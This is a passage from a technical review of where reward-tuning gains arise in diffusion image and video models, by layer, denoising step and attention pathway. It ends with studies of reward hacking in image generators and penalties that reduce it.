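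### The training recipe and the reward

Flow-GRPO itself may push the gain toward the early steps. Its noise schedule adds more than three times as much noise at the second of its ten training steps as at the last, so the pictures in a group differ mostly in ways that early noise can influence. Its KL penalty also favors early changes, because it restricts late ones far more. A model tuned with a different method could spread its changes more evenly. The public PickScore checkpoint trained without a KL penalty would be a good test, because Meral and colleagues split only models trained with the penalty.

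P-GRAFT gets most of its gain from the first half of sampling, even though it uses neither Flow-GRPO's noise schedule nor a penalty at each step. This suggests that the training recipe doesn't fully explain where the gain comes from. What the reward measures, and when during sampling the model determines it, probably matter more.

The two SD3.5-M models differ in a way that fits this view. OCR accuracy depends almost entirely on the early steps, although lettering looks like fine detail. The number and rough shape of a word's letters have to fit the space available, so the model may determine the spelling when it sets the layout. PickScore also reflects colour, lighting and finish, which later steps can still change. That would explain why adding the late vectors raises PickScore by 0.261 even when the early vectors are already active.

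Judging by the attention heads in FLUX.2-dev, GenEval's spatial relations should depend on the earliest steps, but the training results are mixed. CAST's early window raised the position score from 73.29 to 76.90 on FLUX.2-dev, but only from 59.60 to 60.45 on Qwen-Image-2512, which is within the variation between runs. Counting improved by about five points on both models.

Neither the steering-vector test nor P-GRAFT used a reward for fine texture or compressed file size. The late steps would presumably matter more for those rewards, because such details can still change then.

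## Which layers carry the gain

Meral and colleagues also tested the steering vectors for SD3.5-M by depth, adding the vectors of only some of the network's 24 blocks to the base model. For both the OCR and the PickScore model, steering the middle eight blocks gave the largest gain and steering the last eight gave the smallest.

| Blocks with vectors | OCR gain | Share of the full set's gain | PickScore gain | Share of the full set's gain |
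|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.167 | 51% | 0.544 | 38% |
| 8–15 | 0.193 | 59% | 0.746 | 53% |
| 16–23 | 0.048 | 15% | 0.318 | 22% |
| 0–15 | 0.323 | 99% | 1.154 | 81% |
| All 24 | 0.325 | 100% | 1.416 | 100% |

The last eight blocks are almost dispensable for OCR accuracy, but leaving them out costs about a fifth of the PickScore gain.

The early blocks also account for most of the gain in FLUX.1-dev. Meral and colleagues fitted vectors to its PickScore model, then dropped those in the last 38 blocks, where text and image tokens share weights. The vectors left in the first 19 blocks, a third of the total, raised PickScore by 0.923, about three quarters of the 1.240 gain from the full set.

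These figures show where a shift enters the network, which may not be where it takes effect. A vector added after block 3 passes through all the remaining blocks, each of which can combine it with the prompt. A vector added after the last block goes almost directly into the velocity. It changes every patch of the picture in much the same way, so it can do little to put a different word on each sign. Late blocks could matter more in the tuned model, because the effect of a weight change depends on the block's input.

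Meral and colleagues also took the groups from one finished set of vectors instead of fitting new vectors for each group. The image stream did far better when fitted separately, so blocks 16 to 23 might do much better than the table suggests if they were fitted on their own.

### Dividing the credit

The gains from the three groups of eight add up to 0.408 on OCR accuracy (0.167 + 0.193 + 0.048), a quarter more than the full set's gain. On PickScore they add up to 1.608, more than the full set's 1.416 and the tuned model's 1.560.

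The likely reason, as with the early and late steps on OCR accuracy, is that the groups improve many of the same pictures. Suppose the base model misspells ten signs. Vectors in the early blocks alone would correct five and vectors in the middle blocks alone would correct six, but three of those signs are the same. Together the two groups would correct eight signs, not eleven. Some signs might also need both groups at once, which would raise the combined total. The sums show only that the overlap has the larger effect.

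The gain attributed to a group of blocks therefore depends on which other blocks already have vectors. Blocks 0 to 7 raise OCR accuracy by 0.167 on their own, but by 0.130 when blocks 8 to 15 already have vectors. For blocks 16 to 23, the gain falls from 0.048 to 0.002 once all the earlier blocks have theirs. Their share of the full set's OCR gain can correctly be given as either 15% or less than 1%, depending on whether the earlier blocks already have vectors.

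One common remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Blocks 0 to 15 form two groups of eight, so there are only two orders to average. By this average, the first eight blocks contribute 46% of the OCR gain within that range and the next eight contribute 54%. For PickScore, the shares are 41% and 59%. Extending this to all three groups would take two more measurements, one without the first group and one without the second.

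### The largest component does little

A natural shortcut might be to look for the blocks or directions that change most. Meral and colleagues tested this on directions, using the principal components of the base model's activations. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation. Each steering vector, which has 1,536 numbers, can be divided exactly into a part along the top eight components and a remainder.

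In the text stream, the top eight components account for 64% of the OCR vectors' squared length and 54% of the PickScore vectors', compared with about 0.5% for a random vector. The researchers then applied each part separately, in both streams, on 128 prompts per reward.

| Part of the vectors applied | Share of the OCR gain | Share of the PickScore gain |
|---|---|---|
| Top 8 components only | 8% | −14% |
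| All but the top 8 | 106% | 79% |
| All but the top 64 | 107% | 79% |
| All but the top 256 | 88% | 73% |

The top eight components contribute almost nothing to OCR accuracy and, on their own, make PickScore worse. With 256 components removed, a sixth of the total, the vectors still produce most of the gain on both metrics. Their effective part must therefore lie mainly in directions along which the base model's activations vary relatively little.

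This makes some sense if the network's response to a shift depends on the shift's size relative to the usual variation in that direction. If activations ordinarily range over 100 units in one direction and over 1 unit in another, a shift of 5 is small in the first and extreme in the second. The fitting procedure may also leave in large components that have little effect on the velocity, because it starts from the average activation differences and the loss doesn't penalize such components.

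The part of the vectors along the average difference produced most of the gain in PickScore, but not in OCR accuracy. The top principal components did not produce most of the PickScore gain, so the useful part of the average difference probably lies outside them.

### Which layers handle text in an untuned model

If reward tuning improves an ability that the base model already has, it might act in the layers responsible for that ability. Text rendering is the best-studied case. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, looked for the layers that determine which word appears in an image. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the quoted word. While a model generated an image from the first prompt, they replaced the text keys and values in one attention layer with those from the second prompt, then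 used OCR software to check which word appeared in the image.

In Stable Diffusion 3, only layer 10 of 24 responded strongly. In DeepFloyd IF, an older generator, it was layer 17 of 22, and in SDXL it was layers 55, 56 and 57 of 70. These layers' attention parameters make up 0.21% to 0.61% of each model. They also seem specialized. When the second prompt changed both the scene and the word, the picture showed the new word but kept the old scene.

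In Stable Diffusion 3, replacing layer 10's keys and values disrupts the original word much more reliably than it produces the new one, so "one layer writes the text" overstates the result. Staniszewski and colleagues scored how well the characters in the picture matched each word. The replacement cut the match with the original word from 0.544 to 0.266, but raised the match with the new word only from 0.231 to 0.333. (The new word's starting score is not zero because unrelated words share some letters.) In SDXL, where they replaced three layers, the new word scored 0.324, close to the original word's 0.354 before the change.

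### Other properties are less concentrated

Broader tests found no single layer responsible for colour, shape or position. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TexTailor*, changed one block at a time in SD3.5-Large, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, using 633 prompts about these properties. They skipped the block, set its text tokens to zero, or doubled them, then had a vision-language model answer questions about the resulting images. Skipping a middle block usually did little harm. Zeroing the text tokens did more, especially in blocks 0 to 20, but in late blocks it mostly affected fine detail. In FLUX.1-dev, the damage was greater in the 19 two-stream blocks, which also give most of that model's PickScore gain.

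This test overstates the importance of early blocks if damage to the text tokens carries over into later blocks. But the doubling experiment suggests that the blocks do differ, since doubling improved the pictures only when applied to certain blocks. Amplifying the relevant text tokens in a few chosen blocks raised SD3.5's GenEval score from 66.42% to 71.63% without any training.

Details that the prompt leaves open may depend on other layers. Zaleska and colleagues also used their layer-by-layer classifiers on SDXL to predict which president would appear for the prompt "a photo of the USA president", then steered 100 pictures toward Barack Obama.

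| Layers steered | Pictures changed to Obama | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best classifiers | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Selecting the layers helped, mostly because it changed less of the rest of the picture. But randomly chosen layers still worked half the time, so the choice of president is not confined to the 20 selected layers. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, steering after self-attention reduced gender imbalance to 0.085, compared with 0.365 for steering after cross-attention in the same blocks. Cross-attention supplies information from the prompt, and the prompt did not mention gender.

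Tracing a computation in finer detail makes it look even more spread out. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) approximated parts of FLUX.1-schnell's blocks with networks of many simple features, only a few of which are active at once, and used them to calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one. The graph for a single feature typically had 900 to 1,000 nodes, spread over several layers and both streams. Keeping only the most influential nodes still left about 400.

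### A failure that does have one site

The clearest case of a single location comes from a 3D generator, not an image generator. Plattner and colleagues studied broken surfaces in WaLa, which has 32 blocks and takes eight denoising steps. They first searched only the two places in each block where information about the input points enters, and singled out the cross-attention output of block 4 at the first step. They later widened the search to 19 activations per block, or 4,864 replacements for each starting noise, and that output was still the only one that restored the shape at full quality. The other activations that helped were passing on its signal.

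The size of a component was misleading here too. Removing the faulty activation's own largest components did not repair the surface. What did work was shrinking the smaller ones. Any activation matrix can be written as a sum of components with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, its singular values. Plattner and colleagues replaced each strength with

σ′ᵢ = σ₁·(σᵢ ÷ σ₁)^γ

For WaLa, they set γ to 100, so a component 5% weaker than the strongest shrinks to 0.6% of the strongest. This repaired 98.3% of the failures they had provoked on 1,030 scanned household objects. On a second generator, Make-A-Shape, a much milder setting repaired 84.6% of failures in a sample of 130 objects.

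The latents from many starting noises form a single cluster after the first step and separate into two groups, intact and broken, from the second step on. One activation at one step matters so much because a small push just before they separate decides which group a latent joins, and later steps amplify the difference. By the last two steps, no single replacement could restore a broken surface.

Such a search is less promising for a reward gain. The broken and intact surfaces come from the same weights and differ in one yes-or-no outcome, whereas reward tuning can change weights throughout the network, and its gain is an average over thousands of prompts whose images may have different faults.

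### Does reward tuning use the layers that already do the work?

For text rendering, the evidence fits but is weak. Layer 10 of Stable Diffusion 3 would fall in the middle group of SD3.5-M's blocks, which gives the largest OCR gain. Vectors in blocks 0 to 7 can change the text tokens before they reach that depth, while vectors in blocks 16 to 23 come too late to do so and add almost nothing. However, the three groups rank in the same order on PickScore, which has little to do with lettering, so the pattern may only reflect where a constant shift works best in this network. The two models also have different weights and somewhat different blocks, and groups of eight are too coarse to single out one layer.

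The nearest comparison for human preference is *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well each layer of an untuned SD3.5-Large predicts which of two pictures people prefer. Accuracy rose from 58.71% at layer 0 to 71.98% at layer 24 of 38, then fell (chance is 50%). In SD3.5-M, the vectors that raise PickScore most are in the middle third of the network, at a somewhat earlier relative depth. The two results are compatible, because a shift has to come before the layers that turn it into a better picture. But Yang and colleagues gave the model nearly noise-free pictures, whereas most of the PickScore gain arises in the noisy first half of sampling, and layers could play different roles at the two stages.

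None of these studies reset a reward-tuned image model to its base one block at a time, which would directly test where the model's own changes matter. The block-group results apply only to the vectors that imitate the tuned model. Meral and colleagues give no block-group results for GenEval, even though its spatial relations show the clearest sign of unlocking.

None of them trained only selected layers on a reward either. When Meral and colleagues trained steering vectors with Flow-GRPO, they used every block. They also mention Calibri, which uses a reward to train only the factors that scale each block's contribution, but this doesn't test particular layers.

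The closest experiments use supervised training. Staniszewski and colleagues trained two LoRAs for SDXL on 74,285 pictures containing text, one in the three text layers and the other in all 70 cross-attention layers. The larger LoRA improved faster at first, but its pictures began to lose variety after 20 epochs. The smaller one kept improving and ended with better lettering. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuning only the blocks that hold the relevant knowledge improved the target task and disturbed other behaviour less.

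Reward training might not benefit in the same way. Part of the advantage in SDXL came from avoiding overfitting to a fixed set of pictures, while Flow-GRPO generates new ones throughout training. A fair test would be to train one LoRA for OCR accuracy in blocks 8 to 15 of SD3.5-M and another of equal size in blocks 16 to 23. If only the first worked, the late blocks would be a poor place to improve lettering by any method, not just by a constant shift. If both worked, someone would still need to reset blocks in a model trained without this restriction to find out which ones it relies on.

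## Which attention pathways carry the gain

In SD3.5-M, most of the reward gain comes through image tokens attending to text tokens. When Meral and colleagues reset only this pathway to its base-model state, the models tuned on OCR accuracy and PickScore kept only about a quarter of their gains.

An untuned model also depends on attention from image tokens to text tokens to follow the prompt. *Seg4Diff* (2025) blurred this attention in selected layers of Stable Diffusion 3, and the pictures no longer matched their prompts. Blocking it in a tuned model would therefore lower the model's score no matter where the gain came from. Meral and colleagues instead had image tokens attend to the base model's version of the same prompt, which removes only what training changed.

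### Resetting one route at a time

The replacement test repeats four operations at every denoising step:

1. The base model runs on the tuned model's current noisy latent, with the same prompt, and the researchers store its text keys and values from every block.
2. The tuned model runs on the same latent. Its image tokens use their tuned queries and the tuned image keys and values, but the stored base keys and values for text.
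3. Text tokens in the tuned model still attend to tuned keys and values, so the text stream changes as usual.
4. The sampler updates the latent with the resulting velocity.

The base model has to run in full because joint attention updates the text tokens in every block. Staniszewski and colleagues point out that researchers can compute a layer's text keys directly from the prompt embedding in cross-attention models, but not in Stable Diffusion 3.

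Meral and colleagues ran the test on the two tuned models and on the base model with steering vectors. They also reset two other routes in the same way. The table shows how much of its gain each model kept.

| Route reset to the base model | OCR, tuned | PickScore, tuned | OCR, steered | PickScore, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens reading text | 26.4% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 10.5% |
| Text tokens reading text | 89.6% | 40.9% | 93.6% | 43.8% |
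| Text tokens reading image | at least 84.4% | at least 84.4% | at least 84.4% | at least 84.4% |

In one OCR test image, a stone tablet should read "Kingdom of the Sun". The tuned and steered models both rendered the text cleanly, but they reverted to the base model's garbled letters when their image tokens attended to the base model's text keys and values.

In this test, the image stream kept all its tuned weights, but only a quarter of the gain remained. Steering vectors fitted to the image stream alone, which change the text tokens only indirectly, produce most of the gain on both rewards. The tuned models therefore depend on altered text keys and values, but a model could probably get a similar gain with much smaller changes to them.

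The losses in the table overlap because a change can pass from one text token to another before it reaches an image token. For the PickScore model, resetting the first route removes 75.5% of the gain and resetting the second removes 59.1%, which add up to more than 100%.

The fourth pathway, attention from image tokens to other image tokens, is harder to interpret. By the middle of the network, image keys and values already contain information from the text that was added in earlier blocks, so resetting them removes that information along with any change that began in the image stream.

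### Preference scores need text tokens to exchange information

The two rewards differ most when text tokens attend to the base model's text keys and values. The OCR model then loses about a tenth of its gain, while the PickScore model loses more than half. For legible lettering, changing each text token separately seems to be enough, with image tokens then attending to the result. Much of the PickScore change has to spread among the text tokens before image tokens attend to them.

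Earlier work on Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed that reward training can raise preference scores by changing only the text tokens. *TextCraftor* (2024) used rewards to train the text encoder, which turns the prompt into these tokens, and left the image network frozen. In a comparison in *ReNeg* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), TextCraftor raised the HPSv2.1 score from 25.67 to 28.36 (on a scale 100 times the one used above), while training the image network with ReFL raised it to 27.97.

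Meral and colleagues link the PickScore result to evidence that style reaches the picture through text tokens. That evidence comes from *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (Ge, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026), a study of FLUX.2, an untuned model that can take a reference picture along with a prompt. When the researchers copied the text-token activations from a run with a reference into a new run with an empty prompt and no reference, the new picture showed the reference's colour in 100% of cases and its style in 91.8%, but never a person's identity. Colour and style mostly disappeared when the researchers blocked text tokens from attending to the reference, and a person's identity disappeared when they blocked image tokens from doing so.

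The comparison with PickScore holds only for the last part of the route, where text tokens can hold a general look and pass it on to the image. In FLUX.2, text tokens pick up the style from a picture, but in the tuned SD3.5-M models, resetting what text tokens read from image tokens does little harm.

### Putting the gain back

Combining activations from two networks might itself damage the image, making the replaced pathway look more important than it is. Meral and colleagues checked for this by repeating the test on the OCR-tuned model with text keys and values from a steered base model.

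| Source of the text keys and values | Share of the OCR gain kept | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.4% | 20.7% to 31.6% |
| Base model with OCR vectors | 95.2% | 91.9% to 98.6% |
| Base model with PickScore vectors | 44.0% | 38.2% to 49.5% |

Keys and values from a different network do little harm if they contain the right change. The result also shows that the OCR vectors and the OCR LoRA have nearly interchangeable effects on the keys and values that image tokens attend to. The fitting procedure did not guarantee this, because it compared only the two models' velocities.

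The PickScore vectors restore more than the plain base model does, probably because training on PickScore also improves lettering. In Chen and colleagues' tests on SD3.5-M, a LoRA trained on PickScore raised OCR accuracy from 0.601 to 0.716, about a third of the improvement from a LoRA trained on OCR accuracy. The OCR LoRA raised PickScore only from 21.784 to 21.800. OCR vectors would therefore probably restore little of the PickScore model's gain, but Meral and colleagues report the restoring test only for the OCR-tuned model.

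The test treats keys and values as a pair, so it doesn't show whether training mainly changed which text the image tokens attend to (the keys) or what they receive from it (the values).

### How the same shift has different effects

A steering vector is the same for every prompt, so the network has to turn it into different changes for different pictures. Meral and colleagues show how one attention head could do this.

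Let m be the text share, the part of an image token's attention that goes to text tokens. The rest, 1 − m, goes to image tokens. If T is the weighted average of the text values and I is the weighted average of the image values, the head's output is

o = m·T + (1 − m)·I

Text often gets a small share of the attention because there are so many more image tokens. *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Lv, Pan and colleagues, 2025) counts 4,096 image tokens and 512 text tokens in FLUX.1-dev at 1024 by 1024 pixels. If an image token matched every token equally well, text would get a ninth of its attention. A small share can still have a large effect, since *Seg4Diff* found that text values in some layers of Stable Diffusion 3 are much larger than image values.

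Now add one vector δ(key) to every text key and another, δ(value), to every text value. Before the weights are scaled to sum to one, each token's weight is exp(q·k/√d), where q is the image token's query, k is the other token's key and d is the length of these vectors. The shift multiplies every text token's weight by the same factor, exp(z), with

z = q·δ(key)/√d

Image tokens' weights don't change. The ratio of text attention to image attention is therefore multiplied by exp(z):

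m′/(1 − m′) = exp(z)·m/(1 − m)

The head's output changes by

o′ − o = (m′ − m)·(T − I) + m′·δ(value)

The same shift, δ(key), can make one image token draw more from the prompt and another draw less. For example, if two tokens both have a text share of 0.30, the ratio for each is 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. If one token's query points partly along δ(key), giving z = +0.5, its ratio rises to 0.71 and its text share to 0.41. If the other token's query points partly the opposite way, giving z = −0.5, its ratio falls to 0.26 and its text share to 0.21.

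The first token's output moves toward T, an average of the prompt's own values, so the change depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks for a ring engraved "Forever Yours", the output moves toward values computed from those words. With "Jurassic Park Ferns", it moves toward different values, although the steering vector contains neither phrase. The value shift also affects the two tokens differently, since one receives 0.41 of δ(value) and the other 0.21.

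This simple form assumes that every text key moves by the same amount. In SD3.5-M, a steering vector passes through normalization and projection layers before it reaches the keys and values, so the shifts generally differ between tokens. For small changes, Meral and colleagues give a more general formula:

Δo = Σⱼ mⱼ·Δuⱼ + (1/√d)·Σⱼ mⱼ·(uⱼ − o)·(q·Δkⱼ + kⱼ·Δq)

Here mⱼ is the attention weight on token j, and uⱼ and kⱼ are the token's value and key. The second sum moves the output toward the values of tokens that now match the query better. Unlike the simple form, it allows attention to move from one word to another, for example from "ring" to the engraved phrase. It also covers changes to the query, through which image-stream vectors could alter what image tokens read from text.

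The algebra shows that a constant can have prompt-specific effects, but Meral and colleagues don't report how far text shares move in the steered model. Some separate evidence suggests that increasing the text share is useful. Lv and colleagues multiplied the match scores between image and text tokens by a factor above one during the early steps. Combined with a LoRA trained on ordinary captioned pictures, this improved accuracy on spatial relations by a relative 28.3% for SD3.5-M and 16.4% for FLUX.1-dev. Unlike adding the same vector to every text key, multiplying the scores also changes the balance between words.

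### Why a key shift cancels in cross-attention

The video model Wan2.1 is a useful test of this explanation because image tokens in its cross-attention layers can attend only to text tokens. The text share is therefore always one, and a key shift can't raise it.

If an image token gives two text tokens unscaled weights of 3 and 1, scaling them to sum to 1 makes them 0.75 and 0.25. A shared key shift with z = 0.5 multiplies both unscaled weights by 1.65, so they are still 0.75 and 0.25 after scaling. A shared value shift adds the same vector to every image token's output.

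The cancellation occurs only if every text key shifts, including the keys of padding and end-of-text tokens. *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (2026) found that in SDXL, a cross-attention model, the words of the prompt receive only 77% to 80% of the attention. Shifting only the keys of those words would increase their share and reduce that of the other tokens.

Meral and colleagues fitted two kinds of constant to the reward-tuned Wan2.1 model, with both starting at zero. One kind entered only the input from which each block computes its text keys. The other entered the whole text input of each cross-attention layer, so it affected both keys and values.

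| Constant added to | Share of the HPSv3 gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Key input only | −8.0% | −21.3% to 4.5% |
| Whole text input | 108.4% | 96.5% to 121.9% |

The key-only constant had no detectable benefit on these 128 prompts, as the formula predicts. The cancellation is not quite exact because Wan2.1 normalizes its keys after computing them, which leaves a small difference between tokens.

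The second result also shows that a constant can produce a prompt-specific gain without changing the text share. In Wan2.1, nearly all of the direct effect must come through the values, which give every image token in a block the same addition. Later layers must then turn this addition into different changes. For example, it alters the image tokens' next queries, which changes the words those tokens attend to.

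### The two guidance passes

Guidance weights the conditional and unconditional velocities by 4.5 and −3.5, so if steering changes both by the same amount d, the guided velocity changes by

4.5·d − 3.5·d = d

The change is 4.5·d with only the conditional vectors and −3.5·d with only the unconditional vectors. The second change is large and in the wrong direction, so the unconditional vectors alone lower PickScore, as described earlier, and also lower OCR accuracy by 0.046. The conditional vectors alone raise OCR accuracy by 0.344, as much as the tuned model does.

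Fitting separate sets of vectors for the two passes gained 1.46 on a smaller set of PickScore prompts, compared with 1.30 for one set used in both. A shared vector can't adjust the two velocities independently, even though guidance gives them opposite signs.

The unconditional pass can still produce a large gain if training accounts for its minus sign in the guidance formula. *ReNeg* froze Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained only the embedding that replaces the empty prompt, backpropagating the HPSv2.1 reward through the guided prediction. The score rose from 25.67 to 29.16, compared with 26.79 for a negative prompt written by hand. Used as an ordinary prompt, the trained embedding produced dull pictures with no clear subject. It had learned to make the unconditional pass predict something unattractive, which guidance then steered away from.

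Meral and colleagues' unconditional vectors do the reverse, because they copy a tuned model whose two passes changed in much the same direction.

### Why FLUX.1-dev is different

These results on guidance don't apply to FLUX.1-dev, which uses a single pass. The model also differs in having 38 blocks where image and text tokens share weights. Meral and colleagues give both kinds of token the same steering vector in these blocks. On 256 prompts, they kept all the vectors in the two-stream blocks but applied those in the shared-weight blocks to only some of the tokens.

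| Tokens steered in the shared-weight blocks | PickScore gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.923 |
| Text only | 0.615 |
| Image only | 1.053 |
| Both | 1.240 |
| Tuned model, for comparison | 1.346 |

Steering both the text and image tokens in these blocks is better than steering only the image tokens, but steering only the text tokens is worse than steering neither. The change to the text tokens seems to help only when the image tokens change too. This may be partly because the fitting procedure optimized each vector for use on both kinds of token at once. Fitting separate vectors for text and image tokens made no clear difference, with a gain of 1.223.

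The text stream's large role in SD3.5-M therefore may not carry over to FLUX.1-dev. The replacement tests cover only SD3.5-M, so they don't show how much of FLUX.1-dev's gain depends on image tokens reading changed text. They also don't cover the GenEval-tuned model, where changed text keys and values might help the network follow words such as "left".

### The smallest set of vectors

The gain in SD3.5-M is larger in the text stream, the conditional pass and the early steps, so Meral and colleagues fitted new vectors restricted to each of these separately, then to all three at once.

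| Where the vectors act | Numbers to fit | OCR gain | PickScore gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 288,768 | 0.325 | 1.416 |
| Conditional pass | 144,384 | 0.342 | 1.500 |
| Text stream | 141,312 | 0.315 | 1.343 |
| Early steps | 144,384 | 0.310 | 1.161 |
| All three restrictions | 35,328 | 0.308 | 1.150 |

The smallest set has one vector of 1,536 numbers for each of the 23 text-stream outputs. It uses 531 times fewer numbers than the LoRA and recovers 89.5% of the tuned model's gain in OCR accuracy and 73.7% of its gain in PickScore.

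An even smaller set might work for OCR accuracy. Removing the vectors in the last eight blocks from the full set lowered the OCR gain by less than 1%. Removing them from the smallest set too would leave 16 vectors, or 24,576 numbers, but Meral and colleagues didn't test this.

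## Where reward hacking shows up and whether it can be separated from the gain

A share of the reward gain doesn't distinguish better pictures from exploited weaknesses in the reward. If hacking and real improvement arose at different denoising steps or in different steering vectors, developers could remove the hacking and keep the improvement. So far, a separate penalty during training has reduced some unwanted effects, but the same steering vectors that produce the gain also produce others.

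### What hacked pictures have in common

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of training one generator, Janus-Pro, on several rewards. Janus-Pro produces a picture as a sequence of tokens, as a language model produces text. Because it has no denoising steps, the study can show what reward hacking looks like but not when during sampling it arises.

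The HPS reward predicts human preference. The GDino reward uses an object detector to look for the requested objects, and the ORM reward is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The last run combined HPS with GDino.

Training on each reward mostly raised scores on measures similar to that reward. Training on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated pictures that scored higher on aesthetics but matched their prompts less well. Scores in the HPS run began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. Training on GDino or ORM produced plain scenes built around the requested objects, with lower preference and aesthetic scores. Combining HPS with GDino reduced these trade-offs, but the colours stayed unnatural.

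Structural faults appeared under all four rewards, including tennis rackets with impossible shapes, people with duplicate limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. To see whether rewards penalize such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one flawed, for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", it gave the clean picture 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. GDino and ORM gave both pictures the same score in about 70% of pairs, presumably because a distorted object still counts as the right object. The best existing reward, ImageReward, had an accuracy of 0.68, with ties counted as half correct.

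Hong and colleagues then built a detector, ArtifactReward. It prompts a vision-language model with a question about whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". They refined the question's wording automatically, using about 200 labelled pictures. The detector ranked 161 of the 202 pairs correctly and tied on two, for an accuracy of 0.80. It may be less accurate on pictures from other generators, whose faults could look different.

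They also added ArtifactReward to each training reward. The table shows GPT-4o's judgments of how realistic the resulting images were, for Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| GDino | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
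| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The extra reward improved realism in every case but usually lowered the aesthetic score. Even without it, the smaller model's pictures became more realistic than the base model's. Only the larger model lost realism, and only when trained on HPS or GDino alone. Many of the structural faults may therefore come from the base model, and ordinary rewards may fail to correct them. The training curves are consistent with this, since none of the four rewards meaningfully raised the ArtifactReward score. The study is clear evidence that the rewards fail to penalize structural faults, but weaker evidence that training exploits this failure.

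### Longer velocities and harsher pictures

Pan and colleagues found that training with NFT, AWM or DPO lengthened flow-matching models' velocities by 5% to 15%, roughly uniformly over the denoising steps. Some of the visible damage accompanies this growth, including over-sharpened edges, exaggerated contrast and unnatural white balance.

A short calculation links the two observations. The sampler starts from noise ε and ends at the latent x₀, so its steps together move the latent by D = ε − x₀. Suppose that training multiplies every velocity by 1 + δ without changing its direction. The sampler then ends at

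x₀′ = ε − (1 + δ)·D = (1 + δ)·x₀ − δ·ε

The energy of the latent is its average squared length, which becomes

E‖x₀′‖² = (1 + δ)²·E‖x₀‖² − 2δ(1 + δ)·E⟨x₀, ε⟩ + δ²·E‖ε‖²

Pan and colleagues treat the finished latent and the starting noise as uncorrelated, so the middle term is close to zero. When δ is small, the δ² terms are also negligible, so the energy is about (1 + 2δ) times its original value.

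With δ = 0.10, this approximation gives a 20% increase. In the full formula, the first term is 1.21 times the original energy, and the last term adds 0.01 times the noise energy. If the latent and the noise have similar energy, the total increase is 22%.

In the decoded picture, the extra energy appears as stronger variation around the average. Pan and colleagues measured this as luminance energy, the variance of brightness across a picture's pixels. If half the pixels have a brightness of 0.4 and half 0.6, moving them to 0.39 and 0.61 increases the contrast and raises the variance by 21% without changing the average brightness.

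Reward training raised luminance energy by 24% and 46% in the two settings measured. The 46% increase is larger than a 15% longer velocity should produce on its own. Changes in the velocity's direction probably contributed, and the network that decodes latents into pixels may have too.

### Removing the extra length

Classifier-free guidance also lengthens the velocity and causes similar faults. Rescaling the velocity during sampling corrects them. Applying the same rescaling to Pan and colleagues' reward-tuned models barely changed PickScore, but the pictures still had over-sharpened edges and unnatural lighting, and some gained new artefacts.

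The researchers conclude that the tuned network has adapted to its own longer velocities, so shortening them afterwards disrupts its sampling. Alternatively, some of the damage may come from the velocity's direction, which rescaling leaves unchanged. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, excess length is a sign of the damage, but removing it from a finished model does not repair the pictures.

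Limiting the length during training works better. Their method, NormGuard, adds a penalty that applies only when the tuned velocity is longer than the base model's:

penalty = λ·max(0, (‖v(tuned)‖² − ‖v(base)‖²) ÷ ‖v(base)‖²)

A KL penalty, by contrast, applies to any difference between the two velocities. Suppose the base velocity is 10 units long. The KL penalty is the same for lengthening it by one unit as for moving its tip one unit sideways. NormGuard's penalty is 0.21·λ for the first change and only 0.01·λ for the second, so the model can still change direction almost freely.

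The table compares training with and without the penalty. FLUX.2-4B is a small FLUX.2 model. The preference columns show how often GPT-4.1 preferred each version (the rest were ties). Realism is the score from a separate detector of AI-generated pictures.

| Base model, method and reward | Reward, without → with | Preferred, without | Preferred, with | Realism, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
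| SD3.5-M, NFT, PickScore | 0.869 → 0.866 | 30% | 67% | 0.248 → 0.310 |
| SD3.5-M, DPO, PickScore | 0.849 → 0.851 | 20% | 47% | 0.468 → 0.472 |
| SD3.5-M, AWM, PickScore | 0.869 → 0.880 | 23% | 73% | 0.283 → 0.269 |
| FLUX.2-4B, NFT, PickScore | 0.905 → 0.910 | 46% | 51% | 0.239 → 0.274 |
| FLUX.2-4B, AWM, PickScore | 0.886 → 0.886 | 38% | 55% | 0.277 → 0.320 |
| SD3.5-M, NFT, HPSv2 | 0.308 → 0.309 | 47% | 52% | 0.218 → 0.299 |
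| FLUX.2-4B, NFT, HPSv2 | 0.315 → 0.311 | 36% | 60% | 0.240 → 0.274 |

Both judges, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5, preferred the penalized model in all seven settings. The penalty reduced the reward gain most on FLUX.2-4B with HPSv2, by about 9%. On FLUX.2-4B with NFT and PickScore, stopping training early, after 160 of 200 updates, gave a PickScore of 0.898 and a realism score of 0.259, both lower than the penalized model's.

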